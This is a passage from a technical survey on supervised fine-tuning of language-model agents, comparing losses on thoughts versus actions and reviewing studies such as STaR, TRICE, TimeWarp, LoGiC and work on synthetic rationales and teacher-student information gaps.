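The conditional loss has no term for the probability of a thought, but the same weights produce thoughts and actions. An update that makes the right edit more likely after $z_2$ also shifts the probabilities of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the loss does not control in which direction. The shift may help, if the weight change that favours returning 0 in the edit also favours it in the thought, or it may damage reasoning that worked before.

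Sandha and colleagues guard against this with a second term. Their loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the action tokens plus $\beta$ times a drift penalty, which measures how far the model's predictions on the thinking tokens have moved from those of the base model. The penalty preserves the student's way of thinking, whether good or bad, so it suits a student that already reasons well and needs to learn how to act. In the example, it would hold $z_1$ near 0.9.

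Training on the action can also bypass the thought. A language model uses attention weights to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Liu and colleagues show that, along one of the paths through attention, the training signal reaching an earlier token is proportional to its attention weight. When their agents wrote actions, nearly 80% of the attention fell on the prompt, which contains the history, and the rest fell on the thought. Much of this imbalance arises because the prompt is longer. The action term therefore mainly strengthens the direct route from history to action, including when it is part of the full loss. Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse mask, computing the loss on the thought alone for a random share of the examples. This improved results on unfamiliar tasks in most settings.

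*Thought Cloning* (2023) describes an early agent with separate components for generating thoughts and actions. Its training objective combines the two terms, a thought loss and an action loss, with an adjustable weight. At the start of training, the agent continues each thought from the demonstrator's words. The share of these words falls steadily to zero, until the agent continues only from its own. The conditional loss is misleading because the thoughts in the data differ from those the student writes, and this schedule narrows that gap.

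### Two meanings of "action-only"

Researchers use "action-only" and similar labels for both the masked-thought loss and thought-free training. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) train with the masked-thought loss, which they call "masked" supervision. It leaves the reasoning blocks in the text but computes the loss only on tool calls and final answers. Their "full" supervision also computes the loss on the reasoning.

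*TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web agents, compares training on the teacher's full response with standard behaviour cloning "only on action tokens". This baseline is thought-free training, because its training text leaves out the thoughts, plans and memory notes. The evaluation, however, enabled reasoning, planning and memory for all agents, including the baseline, which had been trained to act without them. The baseline's score therefore reflects this mismatch as well as the value of the missing text.

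Identifying a paper's objective requires knowing whether the thoughts remain in the training text and whether they carry loss. The label alone is not enough. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) states that behaviour cloning is typically done on action tokens, which could mean either that the thoughts are removed or that they are kept without loss. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) uses "action-only SFT" for training on actions that a critic model has corrected. The paper's alternative method also trains on reasoning that the critic has rewritten to support the corrected action.

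*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene, and distinguishes two variants of SFT. Decision-token SFT trains on the decision alone. Masked SFT keeps a thought in the context but computes no loss on it. It uses only thoughts that the model itself wrote before any fine-tuning and that led to the right decision. The two variants also differ in learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, so a difference between their results need not come from the mask.

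Using the student's own thoughts makes the conditional loss more informative. In the two-thought example, $z_1$ precedes two thirds of the student's right edits because the student writes it often. The conditional loss averaged over all the student's successful attempts is 1.11 instead of 0.11. Lowering it would make the right edit more likely after both thoughts, but the student would also learn to make that edit after a thought that contains reasons against it.

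### The marginal as a latent-variable problem

Maximising the marginal treats the thought as a latent variable, one that influences the data but does not appear in it. The sum over thoughts has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary the size of MiniMax-M2's, there are about $10^{318}$ possible thoughts of 60 tokens. In a full trajectory, the sum runs over whole sequences of thoughts, because earlier thoughts remain in the context.

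The gradient of the action loss cannot flow back through a written thought, because picking a word is a discrete choice. *Thought Cloning* avoids this in a variant trained without the thought loss, which passes the thought component's raw scores to the action component instead of words. An agent that writes its thoughts as text needs another method.

Statisticians usually work with a lower bound. For any distribution $q$ over thoughts,

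$$\log p(a \mid h) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(z, a \mid h) - \log q(z)\big].$$

The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior $p(z \mid h, a)$, which is the probability that the student wrote thought $z$, given that it took action $a$. If $q$ puts all its weight on the teacher's thought, the right-hand side becomes the joint log-probability, so the full loss is never smaller than the marginal loss. In the example, the posterior probability of $z_2$ is 0.09/0.27, or one third, and the full loss of 2.41 exceeds the marginal loss of 1.31 by $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$. Reducing the full loss far enough therefore guarantees that the student acts like the teacher. Reducing the conditional loss doesn't guarantee this, because it can reach zero while the marginal loss stays high.

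Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between tightening the bound and improving it. The first step sets $q$ to the current posterior, and the second trains the student on thoughts weighted by $q$. If the action probabilities in the example stay fixed, the first round raises the probability of $z_2$ from 0.1 to 0.33 and the success rate from 27% to 43%. The next two rounds raise the success rate to 68% and then 84%. The probability of $z_2$ rises because that thought leads to success more often, and EM doesn't need the teacher's thought to achieve this.

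A simple but sometimes slow way to sample from the posterior is to have the student write a thought and an action, and keep the pair if the action is right. Of 100 attempts in the example, 27 would be kept on average, 18 with $z_1$ and 9 with $z_2$, which matches the posterior proportions. The resulting data cannot include good thoughts that the student never writes.

### STaR and TRICE

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) build a training loop around this kind of sampling. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, writes a rationale (their word for the thought) and an answer for each question. They keep the rationales that reach the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and use the fine-tuned model to write the next round. Questions the model always fails would contribute nothing, so for these they show it the answer and ask for a rationale that leads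 there. They then delete the hint so that the training text reads as if the model found the answer unaided.

STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A baseline fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, start from the marginal log-likelihood itself. They assume that a rationale fully determines the answer, so that $p(a \mid h, z)$ is either 0 or 1. The gradient is then

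$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid h, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid h),$$

an average over the posterior. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one rationale per question. At each step, the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Training then raises the probability of the stored rationale, provided that it is correct. In its full form, TRICE also uses failed attempts to reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

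The stored rationale matters most for hard questions, since a single success keeps a question in training. STaR, by contrast, approximates the gradient of the probability $p$ of a right answer, rather than of $\log p$. Because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, each question's gradient is scaled by the model's success rate on it. Relative to a question the model solves half the time, one it solves 1% of the time therefore has a fiftieth of the weight it would have under the marginal log-likelihood.

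Phan and colleagues compared the methods on Google's PaLM 2-M. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied reasoning tasks) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationale | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Human-written rationales | – | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
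| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

STaR never found a valid rationale for about 8% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard and 20% of those in GSM8K, compared with about 1% for TRICE on both. Plain rejection sampling did slightly better than TRICE on GSM8K, so the gain did not depend on the more elaborate algorithm. Training on human-written rationales, which corresponds to the full loss, trailed both methods by at least 16 points. Phan and colleagues suggest that this loss may favour style over substance, because the wording of an argument takes far more information to specify than the argument itself.

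They also found a danger in rationales written with knowledge of the answer. In an alternative they abandoned, a helper model was given the right answer and was supposed to reason towards it. It reasoned almost exactly as a model without the answer would, then added the right answer at the end, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. Its predictions differed from the uninformed model's by 0.61 nats over the whole reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer. Keeping only rationales that end in the right answer does not remove such cases.

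In these experiments, each question had one short answer to match. But an agent can make the same repair with many different edits, so requiring the teacher's exact action would reject good attempts. Developers can instead use the task's own checker to judge attempts. The method then becomes fine-tuning on the student's successful trajectories, as in *ActICL*, and doesn't use the teacher's thoughts.

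### How many examples the intermediate steps save

Training on the marginal does not require collecting thoughts, but it may require more examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many more. In its model, a fixed rule reads a string of 0s and 1s and appends the next symbol. After $T$ steps, the last symbol is the answer. The learner is given training examples that contain either the whole chain or only the input and answer, and it must find a rule that gives the right answers.

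The number of examples depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of possible rules, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of outputs. For an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of failure, the following numbers of examples suffice, up to constant factors:

$$\text{answers only: } \frac{T d \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{whole chains: } \frac{d \log T \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

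A learner given $m$ whole chains knows the rule's output on $mT$ known strings. If it sees only the answers, it does not know which strings the rule read along the way, and up to $2^T$ chains could have produced each answer. For some classes, the linear dependence on $T$ is unavoidable, because for any learner given fewer than $dT/2$ answer-only examples, there is a rule on which it will probably still be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

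Training on whole chains does not always reduce the number of examples needed. If the class contains a finite number of rules, the logarithm of that number bounds the examples needed, whether the data contain whole chains or only answers. Whole chains can still reduce computation. For rules that compare a weighted sum of recent symbols with a threshold, fitting whole chains is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from answers alone, under a hardness assumption that follows from standard assumptions in cryptography.

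Several papers in 2026 sharpened these bounds. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the factor $\log T$ for whole chains and showed that the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in $T$. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) proved that learning to reproduce the entire chain needs no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning a single step. Li's model allows context that the learner does not have to predict, such as tool observations.

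Li's learning procedure requires too much computation to run. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) obtains the same rate for binary symbols with a majority vote of predictors, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. SFT normally produces a single predictor, and a single predictor that fits every training chain can still need the extra factor $\log T$ in the worst case.

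These bounds treat all thoughts as equally useful. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of thought helps the learner reject wrong rules. Let $h_\star$ be the true rule, and consider every rule $g$ in the class that gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers wrong. The chain-of-thought information is

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{g}\; -\log \Pr\big[g \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same thought and the same answer}\big],$$

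with an infimum in place of the minimum for infinite classes. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, the sufficient number of examples falls from $\log(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ to $\log(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$.

With 1,000 candidate rules, $\delta = 0.05$ and a target error of 1%, this bound requires about 990 examples when training on answers alone. If every rule that misses the target also produces a different thought on at least half of the inputs, $I$ is at least 0.69 and 15 examples suffice. Thoughts unrelated to the answers don't reduce the number of examples needed, but a thought that spelled out the entire rule would reduce it to one.

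These results all assume that the class contains a rule that reproduces the teacher's thoughts and answers exactly. Without this assumption, supervising the thoughts can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues give the example of a class that can fit every answer but none of the thoughts. Every rule then has the same error on thought and answer together, so minimising that error does not help choose between rules, while training on the answers alone still works. A small student may have a similar problem if it can learn a large teacher's actions but not its reasoning. Token-by-token likelihood is less strict than this all-or-nothing error, but it can still use the student's limited capacity on text it cannot reproduce.

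The theorems also don't cover the masked-thought loss. In the model of Joshi and colleagues, that loss would test a rule only on the last step of each chain. A rule could get every last step right and still never generate the chain that leads to it, as in the two-thought example.

The assumption that the thoughts record the process that produced the actions is the least likely to hold for agents. Ouajdi and colleagues, for instance, first executed the tool calls and then had a language model write the user's task and the accompanying reasoning. Training on such reasoning might still teach the student something useful, but the sample-size theorems give no reason to expect it.

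## Where synthetic thoughts come from

The thoughts in a training set may be the teacher's reasoning as it worked, an explanation that a model added later, the student's own reasoning, or an edited version of any of these. In the likelihood formulas, each is just a string $z$ placed before an action $a$. But imitating a thought helps the student choose the action only if an agent in the student's position could write the thought from the history $h$ (so $p(z \mid h)$ isn't negligible) and the action follows from the thought (so $p(a \mid h, z)$ is high).

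Suppose the only information in the `stats.py` task was that a monthly report crashes, and the teacher's first command opened `stats.py`, one of 200 files. The thought "`mean` divides by zero on an empty list" leads to that command, but nothing in the history supports it yet. The thought "I should read the code first" is easy to write but gives no reason to open `stats.py` rather than another file.

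| Source of the thought | What its writer knew | Could it have produced the action? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, while acting | The history, plus anything else the developer gave the teacher | Yes, if the student will have the same information |
| A model explaining the action afterwards | The history and the action, often also the outcome | It did not; a different agent might have reasoned this way |
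| The student, with failed attempts removed | The history | Yes, though sometimes by luck |
| An editor or summariser | The original thought, often also the action | Only if the edit kept the steps that mattered |

The teacher's thoughts need editing when their format differs from the student's. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) converts the runs of an agent called S2 into the format of *UI-TARS* (2025), a model that operates a computer from screenshots. A language model receives S2's plan, its reflection on progress and the code it executed, and combines them into a single thought. The target format asks for a brief plan that ends with a sentence naming the next action. S2 wrote its plan before acting, but the converter also sees the action, so the new thought can include details taken from it. A provider that hides its model's raw reasoning may return only a summary, which can leave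 out the calculation the action depended on.

### A teacher who knows more than the student

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong when a model imitates an expert who had extra information. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model is trained on records of only the expert's choices and their results. The expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize, so the model learns that both boxes are equally likely to be chosen and that a prize follows every choice.

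Both predictions are correct while the expert plays. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although its chance is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize, the model computes

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad \text{but should use} \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

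The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action chosen without knowledge of $\theta$. The action's result is evidence about $\theta$, but the choice of action is not.

A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best, but the expert would be six times as likely to have chosen it. An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence therefore raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%, when the loss should have lowered it to 8%. Each further loss on machine 3 raises that probability again. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues had the imitator treat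 its past choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs and played it in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each run.

The argument has been extended to language models, which read their own words in the same form as everyone else's. In the example with 200 files, a student trained on an informed teacher's thoughts may write that `mean` divides by zero when it is only guessing. Such statements were always right in its training data, so it continues as if it had established the fact. This does little damage if the next observation reveals what the teacher knew, as reading the file would here. The damage is larger when the tools return little that could contradict a guess.

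One remedy is to treat actions as causal interventions, which requires a causal model of what the expert knew. Another is counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues call it. The student takes its own action, which stays in the history, and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss is the negative log-probability that the student assigned to the expert's action. The student learns from histories that contain its own uninformed choices and their real results.

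SFT on a fixed set of trajectories can't do this. Once the student takes an action that isn't in the record, the record has no observation to follow it. Another record that begins with the student's action may come from a case where the expert knew something different. More data or a larger model doesn't help. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving the teacher only what the student will see. However, the expert instructions that MiniMax deletes do little harm if they are the same for every task, because the student can learn to follow them without seeing them. By contrast, a bug's location changes from task to task, so the student has to infer it.

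A success filter can cause the same delusion without an informed teacher. If a teacher opens boxes at random and the developer keeps only the runs that found the prize, the records are identical to those of the expert who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues describe a related problem in agents that condition on a desired outcome and then act as if it were assured. Filtering leaves the wording of a thought such as "I'll try box 1" unchanged, but it removes the runs in which a confident thought turned out to be wrong. Filtering the student's own reasoning has the same effect as filtering the teacher's.

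### Deleting the private thought

The agent in *Agentic-Ideation* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) receives ten references from a published machine-learning paper, searches the literature and proposes a research idea. Few unguided runs arrive at the paper's own idea, so the researchers give the teacher that idea as a target and try to hide from the student that the teacher had it.

At each step the teacher writes two thoughts and an action. In the private thought, it compares progress so far with the target and works out which tool would close the gap. In the public thought, it justifies the same step using only the history, without mentioning the target. Zhao and colleagues select the runs whose final idea matches the target for the training set and delete the private thoughts and the target from them. The student, Qwen3-8B, then trains on 4,646 trajectories with a loss on public thoughts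 and tool calls. STaR deletes its hints in the same way.

Guidance reduced the average number of attempts the system needed for each usable trajectory from 12 to one. On a scale from 1 to 10, four language-model judges gave the trained student's ideas an average overall score of 6.67, compared with 5.90 for the same model before training. Human experts gave scores of 6.45 after training and 5.55 before.

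But deleting the target does not remove the teacher's advantage, because the target still determined the teacher's action and public thought. Deletion creates the risk of delusion described in the box game, since a student that saw the target would know everything the teacher knew.

The success rates give a minimum for how much information remains. If unguided runs succeed once in twelve attempts on a task, any process that always succeeds must differ from the unguided one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ nats per trajectory. Rejection sampling differs by exactly this minimum. Guided generation can differ by more, for example if the teacher searches for an obscure paper that seems relevant only to someone who has seen the target. Over a whole trajectory, 2.5 nats is little, so the harm depends mainly on how far guidance exceeds the minimum.

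Zhao and colleagues did not measure this. Their ablation removes one tool at a time but leaves the guidance in place. A direct test would train the same student on unguided successful runs, which would take about twelve times as much generation, and then compare the two students' ideas and how often their thoughts assert something their searches had not shown. The improvement over the untrained model shows only that the trajectories are useful overall. Idea generation is also more forgiving than debugging, because an agent that commits to an arbitrary direction can still end with a good idea, while one that commits to an arbitrary cause of a crash usually can't fix it.

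### Adding thoughts to recorded clicks

Recordings of people using computers contain no thoughts, so developers who want thoughts must add them afterwards, as Ouajdi and colleagues did for tool calls. *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added an "inner monologue" to recorded actions on screens. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 22,625 tasks that people had carried out on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each.

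The recordings can leak the answer even before anyone adds thoughts to them. In a screenshot taken at the moment of a click, the mouse pointer is already on the correct button. Wang and colleagues therefore use the last distinct frame before the mouse began to move.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then writes the thoughts in several roles. As a reflector, it compares the screens before and after each action and judges whether the action was correct. Training skips wrong or redundant steps, but later thoughts can mention the mistake and correct it. This hindsight is legitimate because the agent will have seen both screens before it writes the next thought. As a generator, the model receives the history and the recorded action, with a red marker where the person clicked, and writes a thought that leads to the action.

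The generator's extra information matters little when the screen shows why a button is the right one. It matters more when a person opened a menu from memory, because the generated thought may state that the setting is in that menu, while a student model that has not learned this can only guess.

Wang and colleagues tested their student models on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop. They distinguish a short description of the next action, a thought followed by that description, and a full version that describes the screen before giving both. The groups in the table used different amounts of data and different settings, so the numbers are comparable mainly within each group.

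| What varied | Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | Screens and actions only | 4.4% |
| Kind of thought in training | Short thoughts in the style of Aguvis | 11.5% |
| | Longer thoughts with reflection | 15.3% |
| Formats in training | Thought and action description only | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of all three formats | 18.5% |
| Format at test time, after training on the mixture | Action description only | 16.9% |
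| | Thought and action description | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action description | 17.6% |

Training on screens and actions alone did worse than the 18.5% model with about as many demonstrations, which suggests that the added thoughts help even though they did not produce the recorded actions. The full recipe also includes general text and other changes, so the thoughts may not account for the whole difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that reflection helps because it teaches the student to correct errors.

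The student trained on the mixture still solved 16.9% of the tasks when it wrote only a one-line description of each action, so most of the benefit remained when it did not write the longer thoughts. Writing them added 1.6 points, or about six tasks, on a benchmark where Wang and colleagues found that small changes, such as a different system date, altered results. They report that Aguvis and UI-TARS had found the opposite, with better results from the action description alone, and attribute the difference to the quality of their own synthetic thoughts. Describing the screen first did not help, apparently because the descriptions included many irrelevant elements.

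### Choosing rationales by how well they predict

Developers can search for a better rationale than the first one a model writes. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, start from about 300,000 finished software projects and have a language model invent a development process for each, including plans, thoughts and file edits. They replace the invented file contents with the real ones. For each step of reasoning $z$, they then sample two alternatives and keep one if it makes the real code $x$ more probable. They repeat this for three rounds, aiming to maximise $\log p(x \mid z)$.

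This score measures only how well the code follows from the thought, so a thought that contained the code would score best. The lower bound on the marginal likelihood also includes $\log p(z \mid h)$, which penalizes thoughts the agent would be unlikely to write, but the search omits this term. The alternatives may not drift far because they are refinements of an existing thought, but the score does not prevent this.

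The search had modest effects when the trajectories made up 12% of the data used to further pretrain Llama-3-8B. On Ruler, a test of finding information in long texts, the score at 65,536 tokens rose from 58.1 without the search to 61.8 with it, but training on the raw code gave 61.0. At 16,384 tokens, the search lowered the score from 87.5 to 87.1. On Helmet, a second long-text benchmark, the search added about half a point at each length. These tests measure reading, so they are weak evidence about whether the chosen thoughts help an agent act.

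### Removing thoughts that later actions do not need

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar score to delete thoughts in *When Should Agents Think?* They noticed that one thought often supports several later actions. In successful runs, they removed all thoughts after a chosen turn and had the model generate each later action four times. Many of the generated actions matched the originals. When they didn't, the model's probability for the original action had usually fallen too, so measuring that probability can replace the slower test of generating actions.

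Their algorithm, LoGiC, goes through a trajectory from the second turn onwards. It deletes the thought $z_t$ and recomputes $\ell_j$, the average log-probability per token of the original action in turn $j$, for the current turn and every later one. The deletion stands only if

$$\ell_j^{\text{before}} - \ell_j^{\text{after}} \le 0.001 \qquad \text{for every } j \ge t.$$

LoGiC puts a thought back if removing it makes the action less likely. Deleted thoughts stay out while the algorithm tests later ones. In the original `stats.py` run, the third thought is that the tests come next. If `pytest` is just as likely without it, LoGiC drops it. The second thought is that the function should return 0, and LoGiC keeps it if removing it makes the edit less likely.

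For a ten-token action, a single deletion can lower the action's probability by at most 1%. Each test compares against the already shortened trajectory, so these reductions can accumulate, and 20 deletions could lower the probability by 18% in the worst case. Like the search for better rationales, the criterion can't detect hindsight. A thought that names the next action because its writer had already seen that action makes the action more likely, so LoGiC would keep the thought.

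Cheng and colleagues applied LoGiC to successful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Qwen3.5-9B to compute the probabilities, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened trajectories. The loss covered the remaining thoughts and all actions, so the student learned to think before acting in only some turns. Compared with SFT on the full trajectories, its success rates differed by at most 1.88 points, and it wrote 4.3% to 20.0% fewer thought tokens. The student skipped the thought in 37% of turns in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, but in only 2% of turns when answering questions with a search tool.

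The savings were larger when they continued with reinforcement learning and applied LoGiC to the student's own successful runs. This stage does not reinforce thoughts that LoGiC would drop, and an added loss term trains the student to end its thinking immediately at the turns where those thoughts occur. The table compares the complete method with ordinary SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday applications.

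| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, with LoGiC | Thought tokens per run, ordinary training | Thought tokens per run, with LoGiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 |
| Question answering with search | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 |

The shorter thoughts learned by imitation did not stay short on their own. When Cheng and colleagues used LoGiC for SFT and then ordinary reinforcement learning, thought tokens in AppWorld rose from 3,330 to 8,574 per run, more than twice as many as with ordinary training throughout. The success rate there was 67.2%, about two points higher than with either of the other methods.

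## Experiments with and without loss on the thoughts

Cheng and colleagues deleted some thoughts and kept the loss on the rest. Developers can also keep every thought in the text but apply no loss to them, or delete every thought. Four studies are relevant to this choice, with mixed results. In two, student models did better when the training target included the teacher's thoughts. In another, adding loss on the thoughts left students less likely to finish a task than before training. The fourth trained a strong open model with no likelihood term on its thoughts, but had no full-loss run for comparison.

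### Web agents trained on different parts of the response

*TimeWarp* tests web agents on simulated versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and some tasks require several of these sites. Each site comes in six designs, most modelled on different periods of the web since about 2000. The teacher, GPT-5, wrote a thought, a plan, a memory note and one browser action at every step. It completed 757 of 768 training tasks, and those trajectories became the training data.

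*TimeWarp* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on all eight combinations of response parts that include the action. A parser removed the parts outside each combination from the target text, so the student learned to respond without them. No training run kept the thoughts in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the results are not direct evidence about the masked-thought loss. The table gives success rates on one design of the sites, for 103 goals with three runs each.

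| Parts in the training target | Encyclopedia | News | Shop | Several sites | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 16.1% | 42.4% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Action, thought | 19.4% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| Action, memory | 18.3% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 36.2% | 25.2% |
| Action, plan | 17.2% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 29.5% |
| Action, thought, memory | 22.6% | 47.0% | 22.2% | 36.2% | 30.7% |
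| Action, thought, plan | 25.8% | 39.4% | 18.5% | 50.7% | 32.4% |
| Action, memory, plan | 21.5% | 47.0% | 33.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| All four | 31.2% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 49.3% | 38.5% |

Every part raised the overall score in every combination, but the thought raised it least. Averaged over the combinations of the other parts, adding the plan raised the score by 7.8 points, the memory note by 4.8 and the thought by 3.4. The student that wrote plans and notes but no thoughts scored 2.6 points lower than the full version, a difference of 8 runs out of 309.

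Plans and notes probably help partly because the agent's context, to save space, holds only the current page and the agent's own earlier responses. A price on a previous page remains available only if the agent wrote it down. Consistent with this, training on the full response more than doubled success on tasks that span several sites but added only 4.6 points on news. An agent like the one that repaired `stats.py`, whose context keeps every command output, needs such notes less.

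It is uncertain how much the thoughts themselves contribute. In *TimeWarp*'s main results, students trained on trajectories from all six designs scored 16.5% with actions alone and 32.7% with thoughts and actions on the design used in the table above, a gain of 16.2 points. The table shows a gain of 2.6 points, from 23.3% to 25.9%, for what appear to be the same settings. The paper does not explain the difference.

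The main results also cover two other students. These scores are averages over all six designs.

| Student | Untrained | Actions only | Thoughts and actions | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.4% | 18.5% | 27.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 28.8% | 12.6% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Training on actions alone lowered every score. The mismatch between this training and the test prompt, which asks for thoughts, may account for part of the drop. Removing the thoughts cut the success rate of Qwen3-4B Thinking, a reasoning model, by more than half. Training on the full response recovered most of that drop but still left the model 1.4 points below its untrained version. The ordinary Qwen3-4B gained 17.3 points from the same trajectories. *TimeWarp* suggests that the teacher's way of reasoning may not have matched the reasoning model's own.

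Unlike the students, GPT-5 also received the expected answer and a step-by-step plan that a person had refined. The sample plan in the planner's prompt ends with the answer to send. Without the human refinement, the teacher succeeded on only 60–70% of tasks in a small trial. Because GPT-5 had this extra information, it may have written thoughts and plans containing claims that the pages it had visited did not yet support, as in the box game of Ortega and colleagues. Two of the three students improved anyway, perhaps because a student can often correct a wrong guess after seeing the next page. *TimeWarp* has no run in which the teacher lacked the extra information, so the harm it did, if any, is unknown.

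### Rationales written after the tool calls

Ouajdi and colleagues compared the masked-thought loss and the full loss on the same text. Their data cover tools for finance, research planning, supply chains and song lyrics. A language model outlined workflows of one to six steps, and software then chose compatible tools, filled in the values and ran the calls. Of 3,203 candidate workflows, 80.8% ran successfully. For each successful workflow, the same model wrote three user tasks, from explicit to vague, with a reference answer and a rationale explaining how the calls lead to it.

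The experiments used 1,000 examples to fine-tune the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 with thinking switched on. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. All runs had the same settings and made three passes over the data. The test had 200 new tasks, with at most eight turns each.

| Student | Training | Tasks answered | Word overlap with reference answer (F1) | Reference numbers matched | Tool calls per task |
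|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 41.0% | 0.07 | 5.51% | 6.37 |
| 4B | Masked-thought loss | 59.5% | 0.15 | 9.83% | 5.33 |
| 4B | Full loss | 35.0% | 0.10 | 5.90% | 4.99 |
| 9B | None | 53.5% | 0.09 | 5.85% | 5.52 |
| 9B | Masked-thought loss | 86.0% | 0.14 | 8.25% | 4.04 |
| 9B | Full loss | 17.5% | 0.05 | 6.35% | 6.68 |

The largest difference, 86.0% against 17.5%, is in how often the student gave any final answer, right or wrong. The 9B student with full loss, which had the lower rate, seems to have kept calling tools until it ran out of turns. If it made one call in each of the eight turns of every unfinished run, those runs alone would contribute 6.6 calls to the average per task, close to the observed 6.68. It might have answered more often with a higher turn limit.

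The turn limit cannot fully explain the 4B results. The student trained with full loss left 65% of tasks unanswered. If it had made eight calls in each of those runs, they alone would have brought its average over all tasks to 5.2 calls, but its actual average was 4.99. Some of those runs must have failed in another way, such as using up turns without a valid call.

The answers themselves differed much less. Assuming the other averages count unanswered tasks as zero, the 4B students matched about 17% of the reference numbers in the tasks they answered, under either loss. At 9B, the figure was 36% with full loss and 10% with masked thoughts. This suggests that the full loss mainly damaged the students' ability to finish tasks. It does not show that the full loss is better, because a student that finishes one task in six may be finishing the easy ones.

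Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the rationales may be the cause, because they describe how recorded calls support an answer and do not necessarily resemble how a model would reason toward it. The writer of a rationale already knew the result of every call. A student that imitates such text may write about results it has not obtained, which would make its thoughts a poor guide to whether it has enough information to answer. Ouajdi and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a student on thoughts that a teacher wrote while acting, and they do not describe the thoughts that the full-loss students produced.

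The masked students learned to act after these rationales but then had to act after their own thoughts. They still improved, so some of what they learned carried over. However, the masked loss also covers the final answers, so they may have learned mostly when to stop and what an answer looks like.

Each result comes from a single training run. The standard errors, at most 4 points for the share of tasks answered, account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. The share answered also depends on the test setup, since the untrained 4B model answered 60.0% of tasks instead of 41.0% in a separate comparison with another data-generation method.

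### Separate terms for reasoning and action

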